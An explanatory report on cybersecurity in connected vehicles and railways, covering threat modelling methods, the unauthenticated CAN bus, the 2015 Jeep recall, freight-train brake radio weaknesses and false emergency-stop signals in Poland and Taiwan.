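# Security failures in connected transport: what goes wrong when fields new to security build networked vehicles and roads

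## What connected transport is, and how security differs from safety

Connected transport means vehicles, roads and control rooms that exchange data over networks as they operate. It includes a car with a mobile connection, the manufacturer's servers, the phone app that unlocks the doors and a traffic light that broadcasts its timing. The National ITS Architecture Team's *A Primer on the Connected Vehicle Environment* (2015), a guide to a US research programme, describes a connected vehicle as one with enough computing and radio equipment to establish its location and status and to exchange messages with other vehicles and the roadside.

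Engineers add these links to provide benefits such as collision warnings and software repairs without a garage visit. The same links let strangers send data to machinery that once only a driver or a mechanic could touch. *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the NIS Cooperation Group (EU governments, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency), identifies 107 risks to such vehicles. It places 14 in the top group, including interference with a vehicle's controls while someone is driving it.

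### One trip, message by message

On a cold morning, a commuter whose car is better equipped than most taps a button in the manufacturer's phone app from the kitchen to warm the cabin. The app sends the command over the internet to the back end, the manufacturer's or operator's servers that communicate with vehicles and phone apps. The back end looks up which car belongs to the account and passes the command on to it.

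The next leg runs over the mobile phone network. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan, 2025) describes this link as persistent, and besides heating commands it carries remote diagnostics, software updates and services that affect safety. In the car, the link ends at a telematics unit, a small computer that the chipmaker Texas Instruments calls the central hub of the car's outside communications. A diagram in Embitel's *Tech behind telematics explained* shows this unit connected to both the back end and the CAN bus, the shared internal network over which the car's control units exchange messages. Control units are small computers that run functions such as the brakes, locks or engine. The driver's tap reaches the bus as a message, and the control unit for the heating acts on it.

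Once the car is moving, the bus fills with other messages, such as wheel speeds, pedal positions and engine readings. The control units in a modern vehicle contain more than 100 million lines of software, according to *Cybersecurity on Connected and Automated Transportation Systems* (Abdo, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

Meanwhile the car finds its location by satellite positioning, using signals from GPS and similar systems, together called GNSS. The receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate its position and the exact time. It sends nothing back to the satellites. The car uses the result for the dashboard map and for the next exchange.

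That exchange is called vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, and it consists of short messages among vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users. Each equipped car broadcasts its position, movements and manoeuvres. According to PIARC's *Connected Vehicle Technology*, this helps other vehicles avoid collisions and helps road operators control traffic. If a driver three cars ahead, hidden behind a lorry, brakes hard, a V2X message can warn the commuter before any brake light comes into view.

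At the junction, the traffic signal transmits its current state and a map of the lanes, which the car can use to adjust its speed and save fuel. Abdo and colleagues say US and European programmes have tested this application widely. Vehicles can also send messages to the signal. An ambulance approaching on the side road requests signal priority, which gives the requesting vehicle an early or extended green, and the commuter waits a little longer at red.

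Other forms of transport have close equivalents. On railways with radio-based signalling, a control centre sends each train permission to run as far as a given point. Ships broadcast their identity, position and course to one another and rely on the same navigation satellites as cars. A robotaxi, a taxi with no driver on board, adds a link to remote staff who can help when it gets stuck.

### The same trip with an attacker in it

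Every one of those exchanges worked because all parties behaved as expected. An attacker deliberately tries to make a system do what its owner does not want. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* lists motives including theft, blackmail, fun, fame and testing a system's defences. On the commuter's trip, the attacker could be a thief who wants the doors open, or a former partner who has no technical skill but still knows the app's password.

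Whether the designers considered the former partner depends on their threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, from whom, and what those attackers can do. For the heating command, they might decide that only the current owner may control the car, and that the attackers include strangers on the internet and people who used to share the account. They might also assume that these attackers can send any request to the back end but cannot enter the server room. Schneider, in *Schneider on Security*, makes writing a threat model the first step of any secure design, because a designer who begins with the defences may defend against the wrong attacker.

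Designers can also protect the wrong thing. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, describes prepaid electricity meters that took credit from a token bought in a shop. The designers of one system protected the amount of credit on the token but not the price per unit, so people could produce tokens with a price so low that the meter ran almost for ever. In transport, designers have more to protect against than crashes. Abdo and colleagues also count congestion and unfairness, because a driver who tricks a traffic signal into giving an undeserved green light delays others at the junction.

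A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can send something into it. By the time the commuter reaches the junction, the car has taken in data through its mobile link, its satellite receiver and its V2X radio, and the back end has accepted a request from a phone. Some entry points are not used on an ordinary trip. *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a rule for airliners proposed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists maintenance laptops and USB devices alongside satellite links and mobile networks. For cars, the equivalent of those laptops and USB devices is workshop equipment.

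Authentication is proof that a message or command comes from the party it claims to come from. The heating command needs it twice. The back end must check that the request comes from the account holder, and the car must check that the command comes from the back end. Roadside equipment can also require authentication. *Smart Car Privacy* (2025) describes a scheme in which a roadside unit compares a vehicle's certificate (a digital credential) with a list of cancelled ones and refuses the request if it finds a match. Such a check establishes who sent a message, but not whether the message is true.

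Spoofing is presenting a false identity, position or signal as a real one. The satellite receiver is the simplest example, because it calculates a position from whatever signals arrive. If someone imitates the satellites convincingly, the commuter's map shows the wrong street. The car then sends the wrong position to its neighbours in V2X messages that carry a genuine credential.

### Chance faults and deliberate ones

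Vehicle makers practiced safety engineering long before vehicles were connected. It aims to prevent harm from faults and accidents, and traditionally assumes that no one causes them on purpose. Menon and Vidalis distinguish safety, which deals with accidental failure, from security, which deals with malicious attack. They note that each field has its own assessment methods and standards for acceptable risk, though Anderson, in *Safety and Security*, finds the two increasingly entangled.

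Aviation has the most explicit version of the safety method. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for certifying airliners, the permitted frequency of a failure falls as its consequences get worse. A failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people should have an average probability of about one in ten million or less per flight hour. The limit is one in a billion for a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Engineers meet these limits largely through redundancy, meaning a second, independent way of doing the same job. The FAA treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement. It also requires designers to assume that any single part will fail, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability.

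A small example shows why redundancy works so well. Suppose a car loses its brakes only if a main control unit and its backup both fail in the same hour, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any hour of driving. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000,

or one in a trillion. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, covers 365 million hours a year. Somewhere in that fleet a main unit fails about once a day, and so does a backup. Both fail together in one car about once in 2,700 years.

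Safety engineers know how this calculation can mislead them. If a failed backup goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the coincidence becomes a thousand times more likely, and the fleet should expect one about every three years. That is why the FAA singles out latent failures, which give no sign when they occur. It also treats two failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, meaning that no single cause could produce both.

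An attacker is exactly such a cause. The general rule for two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and independence is what makes the last term one in a million. For someone who has found a way to trigger both faults, the last term is close to one. The first term changes its meaning as well: it is now the chance that somebody decides to try, which no test of the parts can measure. One successful attempt a year gives the fleet one double failure a year instead of one in 2,700 years, and every component is as reliable as it was before. Even half the ability is worth a good deal. An attacker who could disable only the main unit, but in all million cars for an hour, should expect about one of them to lose its backup by chance in that hour.

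Designers therefore need backups that won't fail along with the main system, whether the cause is wear, bad luck or an attack. Two satellite receivers on the commuter's car protect against one of them breaking, but not against a false signal, which reaches both. A position estimated from wheel speeds and steering is less accurate, but someone faking satellite signals does not automatically control it.

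Safety engineers consider design mistakes as well as parts wearing out. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the main international standard for the safety of car electronics, covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures, which come from design mistakes and so recur in every copy. The 2018 edition also added references to cybersecurity, but the standard's scope is hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. A design mistake that has an effect only in a very rare situation can seem tolerable when that situation arises by chance, but an attacker looks for the situation and deliberately brings it about. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* notes that nothing stops an attacker from buying the same model of vehicle to study and practise on.

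Anderson and Needham named the two conditions after Murphy, of Murphy's law, and Satan. Programming Murphy's computer means coping with things that go wrong, while Satan's computer gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They were writing about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify one another, but the description also fits a car that takes instructions from a network.

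Security has no real counterpart to the one-in-a-billion safety target. Component failure rates stay fairly steady from year to year, whereas attackers change their methods when a defence appears. The NIS Cooperation Group asked national experts to rate each risk by category for impact and likelihood, and the worst rating they gave was "critical" impact with "medium" likelihood. These categories are a reasonable way to rank risks, but a manufacturer can't use them to work out how many attacks to expect.

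### Fields that meet attackers for the first time

Airliner safety is a mature discipline, but its general rules have been slow to account for this difference. The FAA asks engineers to consider events from outside the aircraft, such as lightning, ice and bird strikes, but its guidance expressly excludes sabotage from that category. This omission mattered little while an aircraft's electronics had few outside connections. When it proposed a new general rule in 2024, however, the FAA found its own airworthiness rules "inadequate and inappropriate" for the vulnerabilities that networking brings. Since the Boeing 787, it had protected networked aircraft through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one design at a time. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) cover Honeywell's proposal to connect the "previously isolated" electronics of a Boeing 757, a design from the early 1980s,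 to outside networks. The FAA wrote there that its existing regulations had not anticipated such an arrangement. As of 1 June 2026, the agency had still not sent a final version of the general rule for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

Cars, trains, ships and traffic signals have all changed, in some form, from isolated equipment to equipment that acts on messages from outside. Do fields that face attackers for the first time build systems with recognisable kinds of weakness, and if so, why?

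Security failures in connected transport may happen because newcomers keep assuming that nobody causes faults on purpose. The FAA's experience fits this explanation, as does the NIS Cooperation Group's observation that the EU created type approval, the official certification a vehicle model needs before it goes on sale, mainly to ensure traffic safety. But experienced fields fail as well. Anderson and Needham report that specialists routinely find errors in well-known protocols years after publication, and that surveys of banking systems and utility meters traced most security failures to blunders in design and management. Banks had these failures despite centuries of experience with thieves. So even a long list of security holes in cars would not show that inexperience caused them. For that, newcomers would have to make mistakes that veterans mostly avoid, or take longer to correct the ones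 both make. There are also other possible explanations, such as old equipment that costs too much to replace, or a supplier who does not bear the consequences of a failure.

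## How threat models for vehicles are made, and what they leave out

UN Regulation No. 155 makes a cybersecurity risk assessment a condition of type approval for vehicles. It has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022, according to Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*. The quality of an assessment depends on its list of attackers and its estimates of what each could do, and both are easy to get wrong.

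### Who attacks, and with what access

Threat models for transport draw on roughly seven kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Aim | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | The car, its parts or its contents | Minutes beside the car, or a stolen account |
| Extortionist | Payment for restoring a service or keeping data private | Usually remote, through the back end |
| Fraudulent owner or driver | A higher resale price, longer working hours, more speed | Unlimited time with the vehicle, and genuine credentials |
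| Selfish road user | A shorter journey | An ordinary vehicle that can send V2X messages |
| Insider | Money, revenge or curiosity | Workshop tools or a staff account on the back end |
| Supplier under state pressure | Whatever the government wants, such as espionage or sabotage | The design itself, and routine software updates |
| Researcher | Publication, and usually a repair | A purchased car or spare part, with no time limit |

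*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sorts attackers by access instead of motive. A stranger gets minutes or hours with a victim's car, while a workshop gets hours or days and has the right tools. An owner has no time limit, and neither does an analyst who buys the same part and studies it in a laboratory. A remote attacker can use only what software can reach.

Motive still matters, because it determines what people will risk. Schneier (1999) points out in *Attack Trees* that a company worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail, while one worried about organised crime has to plan for attackers who are willing to go to prison.

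Suppliers under state pressure are especially hard to design against, because their access is legitimate. The NIS Cooperation Group reports that in 2022 a tractor manufacturer remotely disabled stolen vehicles during the war in Ukraine. Few people would object to that use, but it shows that the manufacturer kept considerable control over machines it had already sold. Lawsuits and lost customers normally deter manufacturers from abusing such control, but the group worries that a government could force one to do it anyway.

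### STRIDE, a checklist of threats

After listing the attackers, designers need to work out what those attackers could do. A common method is STRIDE, named for the initials of six kinds of threat. Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* credits Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg with creating it in 1999.

The designers first draw the system as boxes joined by arrows that show where data flows. For the commuter's heating command, the boxes are the phone, the back end, the telematics unit and the control unit for the heating. They then mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust, such as from the public internet into the back end. Finally, they check whether each of the six threats applies to each part of the diagram.

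| Threat | What it violates | Example for the heating command |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger poses as the account holder |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the command on its way to the car |
| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | A user denies sending a command, and no record settles it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The back end reveals the car's location to another customer |
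| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests stops the app working for everyone |
| Elevation of privilege | Limits on what each user may do | A user with permission only to see the battery level unlocks the doors |

The checklist quickly produces long lists. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which applies car makers' methods to energy storage, identifies 37 threats across seven functions and eleven assets, and derives 24 security goals from those threats.

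Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE for novices, who might otherwise miss important threats. It also warns that the method can miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. For example, STRIDE could miss a car that broadcasts a false position under its own genuine certificate. The problem fits STRIDE's six categories badly because the sender's identity is real and nobody altered the message in transit. Microsoft lists the belief that all authenticated users mean well among the assumptions designers should challenge. Designers in a field new to security therefore gain the most from STRIDE, but they may lack the experience to spot what it misses.

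### Attack trees

STRIDE does not reveal which attack is easiest. For that, Schneier proposed attack trees. The designers start with the attacker's goal and split it into the ways of reaching it. Where the branches are alternatives, the attacker needs only the cheapest. Where an attack takes several steps, their costs add up. Suppose the goal is to send a command to somebody else's car, and the costs (all illustrative) are as follows:

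- Through the customer's account: $200 to identify the account plus $800 to get past the login, or $1,000 in total.
- Through the owner's phone: $3,000 to steal it while it is unlocked.
- Through the manufacturer: $20,000 to bribe an employee who has access to the back end.

Reaching the goal costs the attacker $1,000, the cost of the cheapest branch. If the manufacturer strengthens the login so that getting past it costs $5,000, the total cost of the account route rises to $5,200. The attacker would then switch to stealing phones, so the cost of reaching the goal rises only to $3,000.

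The cheapest branch also depends on how many cars the attacker wants. For a thousand cars, stolen phones cost $3 million and accounts cost $1 million at the original price, but bribing the employee may still cost $20,000. At that price, the bribe is by far the cheapest way to reach a thousand cars, even though it is the most expensive way to reach one. Designers who draw the tree for a single car will miss this.

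### Rating one flaw, for one car and then for a million

The car industry's main cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, dates from 2021. Its procedure for threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) bases risk on an attack's impact and its feasibility, meaning how little effort the attack takes.

Suppose a back end checks that a customer has logged in, but not that the car named in the request belongs to that customer. Any customer could then stop any car's engine from starting by sending it a command meant for stolen vehicles. The scales below are either defined by the standard or given in it as examples.

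1. The assessors identify the asset, which is the power to command a car. Only the owner should have it.
2. They describe the threat and the damage. Another customer immobilises the parked car, and the owner loses a day's use of it, worth $200.
3. They rate the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Here the operational impact is moderate and the rest are negligible. Taking the highest, the overall impact is moderate.
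4. They look for attack paths, perhaps with an attack tree. An ordinary customer account is enough.
5. They rate feasibility by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. Up to a week of work scores 1, a proficient attacker scores 3, and the other three score 0. The total is 4, and any total up to 13 counts as high feasibility.
6. They look up the risk value, from 1 to 5, in a table. Moderate impact and high feasibility give 3, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025).
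7. They decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it.

Now suppose a million cars use the same back end. Each owner still loses a day's use of a car, so every answer in the list stays the same and the risk value is still 3, even though the possible loss has risen from $200 to $200 million.

Even that figure is too low. If each car needs a garage visit and the garages can handle 20,000 cars a day, the last owner waits 50 days and the average owner about 25. At $200 a day, the average loss is $5,000 per car, or $5 billion in total. Scale has also made the impact on each owner worse, since the average owner now loses a car for most of a month. The assessors could reasonably raise the impact to severe, which would bring the risk value to 5, the top of the scale, but this is a rise of only two points for a loss 25 million times as large.

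Average losses per car also hide the difference. In a fleet of a million cars, one flaw might let attackers immobilise about 1,000 cars a year, scattered across the fleet, which the manufacturer's breakdown service can absorb. Another might carry a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that somebody immobilises the whole fleet at once. Any given owner is equally likely to be stranded in either case, but with the second flaw the manufacturer would have no stranded cars in almost every year and then a million in a single day.

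The cause is how the standard measures damage. According to *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022), the minimum list of damage covers harm to road users, in the four categories above. Breier and Hou note that a company may add categories for its own losses. In their method for hardware attacks, they also record whether an attack affects one vehicle or several, and they require stronger evidence of protection if it affects several. Manufacturers could sensibly do the same for customer accounts.

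### The EU's assessment of January 2026

The NIS Cooperation Group assessed vehicles at the level of whole fleets and supply chains. Its assessment is dated 30 January 2026 and can be downloaded from the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), alongside general guidance on suppliers.

The group worked in three phases. National experts from various sectors first identified the 107 risks, then rated them and gave their reasons. Finally, delegates from the member states discussed the results in a workshop and follow-up talks, and drew up the conclusions.

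The 14 top risks share the worst rating, "critical" impact with "medium" likelihood. The group lists them in no particular order, so a manufacturer can't tell from the assessment which to tackle first. Three concern the systems that make driving decisions, three the vehicle's controls, two its sensors, and two the cloud and back end. Another two concern suppliers under state pressure, one concerns communication links, and one concerns charging equipment.

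The group considered the controls and decision-making systems particularly critical because attacks on them could kill people. It also called communication links and back ends critical, largely because they are exposed to the public and offer attackers a way in. It considered sensors a less likely way in, provided they only pass on their data as intended.

The group gave a medium likelihood to two very different risks. One is sabotage through a coerced supplier, which it describes as a "black swan" and "not highly likely". The other is an attacker using a car's communication links to reach its other systems, which researchers have demonstrated since 2015. The experts also gave data collection by high-risk suppliers a lower impact score because it is already happening, which would seem to justify a higher likelihood score rather than a lower impact score.

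The experts had no incidents to count for some risks. The group stated that, as of January 2026, nobody had recorded an attack directly on a vehicle's onboard AI. Researchers had fooled such systems in demonstrations, and the experts considered real attacks plausible. They added that such an attack would be hard to prove, so the lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. Without recorded cases, the "medium" rating here is an informed guess.

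### How far the ratings can be trusted

Manufacturers' own assessments depend on guesses as well. Breier and Hou took one laboratory attack on a car component and scored it with the standard's example points. The total was 27 (very low feasibility) for the first person to develop the attack. Once the method is published, the total falls to 21 (low) for a stranger, 15 (medium) for a workshop and 11 (high) for the owner. If the impact is major, the risk value for the same component therefore ranges from 1 to 4, depending on who the attacker is and whether the method has been published. Assessors who rate feasibility as "very low" are claiming that the component resists attack, whether or not anyone has tested it.

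Companies also differ in how they apply the standard. In *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (2023), Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues drew on their own industry projects and on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. They found inconsistent evaluations and uncertainty about how to keep ratings up to date. Suppliers and their customers typically share as little information as they can, although a vehicle is difficult to assess without knowing its components. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes similar inconsistency from the supplier's side. According to Breier and Hou, it found that analysts understood the "opportunity" score in very different ways.

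Critics disagree about the remedy. The standard offers its scoring weights only as examples, and companies may change them. *PSP Framework* (2023) nonetheless treats the weights as fixed and says they can produce misleading results. Costantino and colleagues see a danger in giving companies this freedom, because without set thresholds two companies can find the same risk in the same kind of part and treat it differently. Their complaint is more serious for anyone comparing manufacturers.

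Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often vehicle assessors agree with one another. Evidence from other fields is mixed. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 experts ranked ways of attacking a system. Individuals varied enough to make their advice inconsistent, though pooling their opinions helped. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), on payment software, reported much closer agreement. Eight people followed a detailed scoring guide after two practice examples and matched the original assessor's severity band in 111 of 120 ratings.

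A good scoring guide would probably make vehicle ratings more consistent, but it would not ensure that they were correct, because everyone using it would miss whatever it leaves out. The energy storage study was more cautious and rated every threat on impact alone, not feasibility, because a general method has no data about a particular site. That avoids false precision, but it gives a manufacturer with hundreds of threats less help in deciding where to spend money.

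### The owner as attacker

Breier and Hou say that assessors easily overlook the vehicle's owner as an attacker. Owners can harm others by disabling a speed limiter, or by falsifying the odometer's mileage so that a worn car looks newer and the next buyer overpays. Assessors can miss these attacks because the standard rates harm to road users, and an owner who attacks their own car seems to harm nobody else.

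This fraud is much older than connected cars. The US Congress banned odometer tampering in 1972, when odometers were mechanical. The tachograph, which records a lorry's speed, distance and driving time, has a similar history. European law has required tachographs since the 1970s so that inspectors can check whether drivers rest. A driver may want to work longer than the law allows and an employer may want the delivery made, so the two people with the most access to the instrument can both have a reason to falsify it, even though a tired driver endangers everyone else on the road.

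Authentication does little to stop an owner or driver whose credentials are genuine. Two of the standard's three example methods for rating feasibility can also underrate attacks by these people. The simplest method considers only how the attacker reaches the system, and rates anything that requires physical access "very low". A second, based on a general scoring system for software flaws, always gives physical access the same rating. Both would therefore give the lowest feasibility rating to tampering with an odometer by hand, even though dishonest sellers have done this for generations. Under the third method, a points system, the owner's unlimited opportunity scores zero, which correctly raises the feasibility rating.

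The long record of fraud suggests that transport engineers had dealt with attackers before. The designers of tachographs and odometers knew that users would cheat, and legislators wrote laws about it. If designers of connected cars still left the owner out of their threat models, they lacked knowledge that their industry already had.

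## Commands obeyed without proof of who sent them

A control unit on a CAN bus acts on any well-formed message, without proof of who sent it. The Bosch engineers who released the network in 1986 did not have an opponent in mind, unlike the designers of tachographs, who expected drivers to cheat.

### Why CAN messages carry no proof of identity

*SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, traces CAN's design to a wiring problem. By the 1980s cars contained many control units, connected point to point by separate wires. Fifty units form 1,225 possible pairs, and wiring even a fraction of them makes a car heavy and expensive. CAN replaced those connections with two wires that all the units share.

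Any unit may transmit when the bus is quiet, and every other unit receives the message. Each message starts with a number that labels its content, such as wheel speed, and also sets its priority. If two units start transmitting at once, the message with the lower number goes first. The sender doesn't need to know which units will use the message, so one wheel-speed reading can serve the brakes, the dashboard and the gearbox, and engineers can add another unit without changing those three. By convention only one unit sends messages with a given number, but the standard gives receivers no way to check that a message came from that unit.

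Bosch designed each unit to count its own transmission errors and leave the bus if the count gets too high, so that one broken part can't block the rest. This safety measure handles a unit that garbles its messages, but a unit that sends correctly formed false messages doesn't trigger it.

Leaving out proof of identity was sensible in 1986. The manufacturer had fitted every unit on the bus, and an outsider who wanted to add one had to get into the car with tools. An attacker with that access had simpler options, such as cutting a brake hose. Proof of identity would also have used processing power that the small computers of the time could hardly spare.

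This reasoning holds only if outsiders cannot reach the bus, but the telematics unit connects the bus to the mobile phone network. An attacker who takes control of that unit can send messages that look exactly like those from a part the manufacturer installed.

### Checksums and authentication tags

CAN messages include a checksum, but it only catches accidental errors. A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from the message by a public rule. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. Suppose the rule is to add up the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. For the message 47, the sum is 11, so the check digit is 1. If interference turns 47 into 41, the receiver calculates 5 instead of 1 and discards the message.

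Real checksums are longer. A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so a randomly garbled message has about one chance in 65,536 of passing the check. CAN's checksum has 15 bits, which doubles that chance. But a longer checksum doesn't stop a forger, who can compute it with the same public rule the sender uses, just as anyone who wants the receiver to accept 41 can attach a 5.

The sender of a message calculates an authentication tag from the message and a secret key. The receiver checks the tag by repeating the calculation with the same key, so a forger who lacks the key can only guess. AUTOSAR, a software standard that car makers share, suggests 24-bit tags, according to Serag and colleagues, which allows 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible values. At 100 guesses a second, a forger would need nearly two days on average to succeed once, while a receiver that raises an alarm after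 ten bad tags would raise it within a second.

Without a further check, an attacker can record a genuine tagged command to unlock the doors and send it again the next day, and the tag will still be valid. Designers therefore include a counter in the tagged message, and the receiver rejects any count it has already seen.

### From a test car to a recall

In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Czeskis, Roesner and colleagues tested the effects of this missing proof on a 2009 production car. They found that access to the car's internal network was enough to control critical parts. They could apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did with the pedal.

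In 2011, the same research group reached a car's internal network from outside, including over its mobile phone connection. This answered the objection that an attacker would first have to be inside the car.

Many people outside the field first heard of the problem on 21 July 2015, when a magazine described how two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had remotely affected the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition of a Jeep Cherokee. Two days later Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, a summary of the US safety regulator's inquiry, traces the weakness that allowed long-range attacks to a communications port "unintentionally left open" on the mobile network. An outsider could use that port to reach the car's entertainment unit, and through the unit, the vehicle's controls.

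Fiat Chrysler and its network provider, Sprint, could block that port without touching the cars. According to the *Statement* from Stellantis, Fiat Chrysler's successor, the block was in place by 23 July and owners didn't have to do anything. Software updates for the entertainment unit followed. The regulator reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of which arrived after the magazine article, and confirmed none of them. It concluded that the remedies appeared to have eliminated the vulnerabilities.

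Those remedies closed the way in but gave the brakes and steering no means of checking where a message came from, so the car's protection still depended on keeping intruders off the bus. FCA's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, called the problem a defect "which relates to motor vehicle safety", putting a security hole in the same legal category as a faulty airbag.

### The rear brakes of American freight trains

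American freight trains used to end in a caboose, a wagon for crew who kept watch on the rear. Railways replaced it with a device on the last wagon that reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes when the locomotive sends a command.

The radio link between a locomotive and its end-of-train device, like the CAN bus, doesn't verify who sent a command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol*, an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency first published in July 2025, explains that the link relies on a checksum. The device can therefore reject a garbled brake command, but it can't tell whether a command came from the locomotive. CISA warns that an attacker could stop a train suddenly or induce brake failure, though it knew of no case in which anyone had done so. Some traffic signals have also accepted priority requests without verifying who sent them.

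The design dates from the 1980s, when restrictions on radio frequencies made interference unlikely, according to TechRadar's *A ticking time bomb*. Radio equipment has since become far easier to get. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* gives a history that shows the industry had plenty of warning.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Someone first reports the weakness to the Association of American Railroads (AAR), as the researcher Neil Smith later learned |
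| 2012 | Smith finds it independently and works with CISA's predecessor to get it fixed |
| 2016 | The *Boston Review* publishes an article based on Smith's findings, and the AAR disputes it |
| 2018 | A second researcher, Eric Reuter, finds it and presents it at a conference |
| 2024 | Smith submits the findings again |
| 2025 | CISA publishes its advisory, and the AAR announces a replacement |
| 2026 | Planned start of the replacement |

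The researchers and the AAR argued for years about proof. Smith says the AAR wanted a demonstration on a real railway, not in a laboratory. TechRadar reports that the AAR also refused access to working sites, so the researchers could not meet the demand.

The size of the danger is still disputed. Smith has said that an attacker could derail trains or shut down the entire national network. CISA told SecurityWeek that a widespread attack is unlikely because an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. CISA's argument is persuasive for the national network, where an attacker would need people in many places, but less reassuring for a single train.

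Siemens, which makes some of the devices, plans no software fix because the weakness is in the shared protocol. If one company added authentication, its devices could no longer work with everyone else's. The railways have to upgrade about 70,000 devices, 45,000 at the rear of trains and 25,000 in locomotives.

Estimates of how long this will take differ widely. TechRadar expects full deployment no earlier than 2027. In CyberInsider's *CISA warns of 12-year-old flaw that could halt trains across the US*, Smith estimates five to seven years and $7 billion to $10 billion. The cost comes to at least $100,000 per device, so the estimate either covers much more than the devices or is too high. When CISA last revised its advisory, in September 2025, it still listed every version of the protocol as affected and described the replacement as something the AAR was "pursuing". Even if the work started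 on time, 21 years passed between the first report and the first new device. Inexperience can't explain most of that delay, though it might explain the original design.

### Emergency stops from unknown senders

There is a good reason to accept emergency stop commands from anyone. A railway worker who sees a lorry stuck on a crossing should be able to halt every train nearby without delay. Safety engineers usually treat a stationary train as safe, so they worry much more about a stop command that fails to arrive than about a false one.

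Polish trains have a radio-stop signal that activates their emergency brakes without proof of who sent it. Over a weekend in August 2023, unauthorized people sent it repeatedly. Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed in at least four regions. More false signals followed after police arrested two suspects that Sunday. According to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*, PKP PLK, which manages the tracks, said these later signals stopped 25 trains, with an average delay of seven minutes. The company also said passengers were never in danger, because the radio-stop system is separate from the equipment that controls rail traffic.

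The two suspects, men aged 24 and 29, were accused of sending three of the Sunday signals. One was a police officer, whose force soon dismissed him. A court ordered both men held for three months. Staff radios had reportedly played the Russian national anthem, which suggested sabotage, though Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) mentions a cybersecurity website that thought a prank more likely. It is unclear how the prosecution ended, or how much of the Polish network still accepts a stop signal from an unidentified radio.

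PKP PLK was probably right that the trains were safe, which is why such a weakness can last. Authentication would also add a danger. If a railway sends 50 genuine emergency stops a year and authentication wrongly rejects one in 1,000, perhaps because a radio has an out-of-date key, trains would ignore a real emergency about once every 20 years. A single collision could do far more harm than many seven-minute delays, so a railway that adds authentication has to make it extremely reliable, for instance by testing every radio's key at the start of each shift.

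Taiwan's high-speed railway had radios that identified themselves, but this did not prevent a false alarm. Late on 5 April 2026, its control centre received an alarm that seemed to come from a maintenance department's handheld radio, and four trains made emergency stops. Trains were running normally again after 20 minutes, according to the operator's account in *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail* (Shan, 2026). In October, prosecutors indicted a university student, according to *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

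The radio system's settings had reportedly not changed in 19 years, according to SC Media's *Taiwanese student arrested for halting high-speed trains with radio hack*. Anyone who learns an identification code can use it. *高鐵無線電遭盜接 鐵道局揪3缺失* (李, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Railway Bureau found shortcomings in how the operator monitored the system, managed its identification codes and maintained equipment. The operator has since added monitoring and an encrypted identity check.

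### What authentication costs inside a car

Car makers already have a standard way to authenticate CAN messages, AUTOSAR's Secure Onboard Communication, which adds a tag and a check that the message is fresh. It is difficult to fit into CAN, which dates from 1986.

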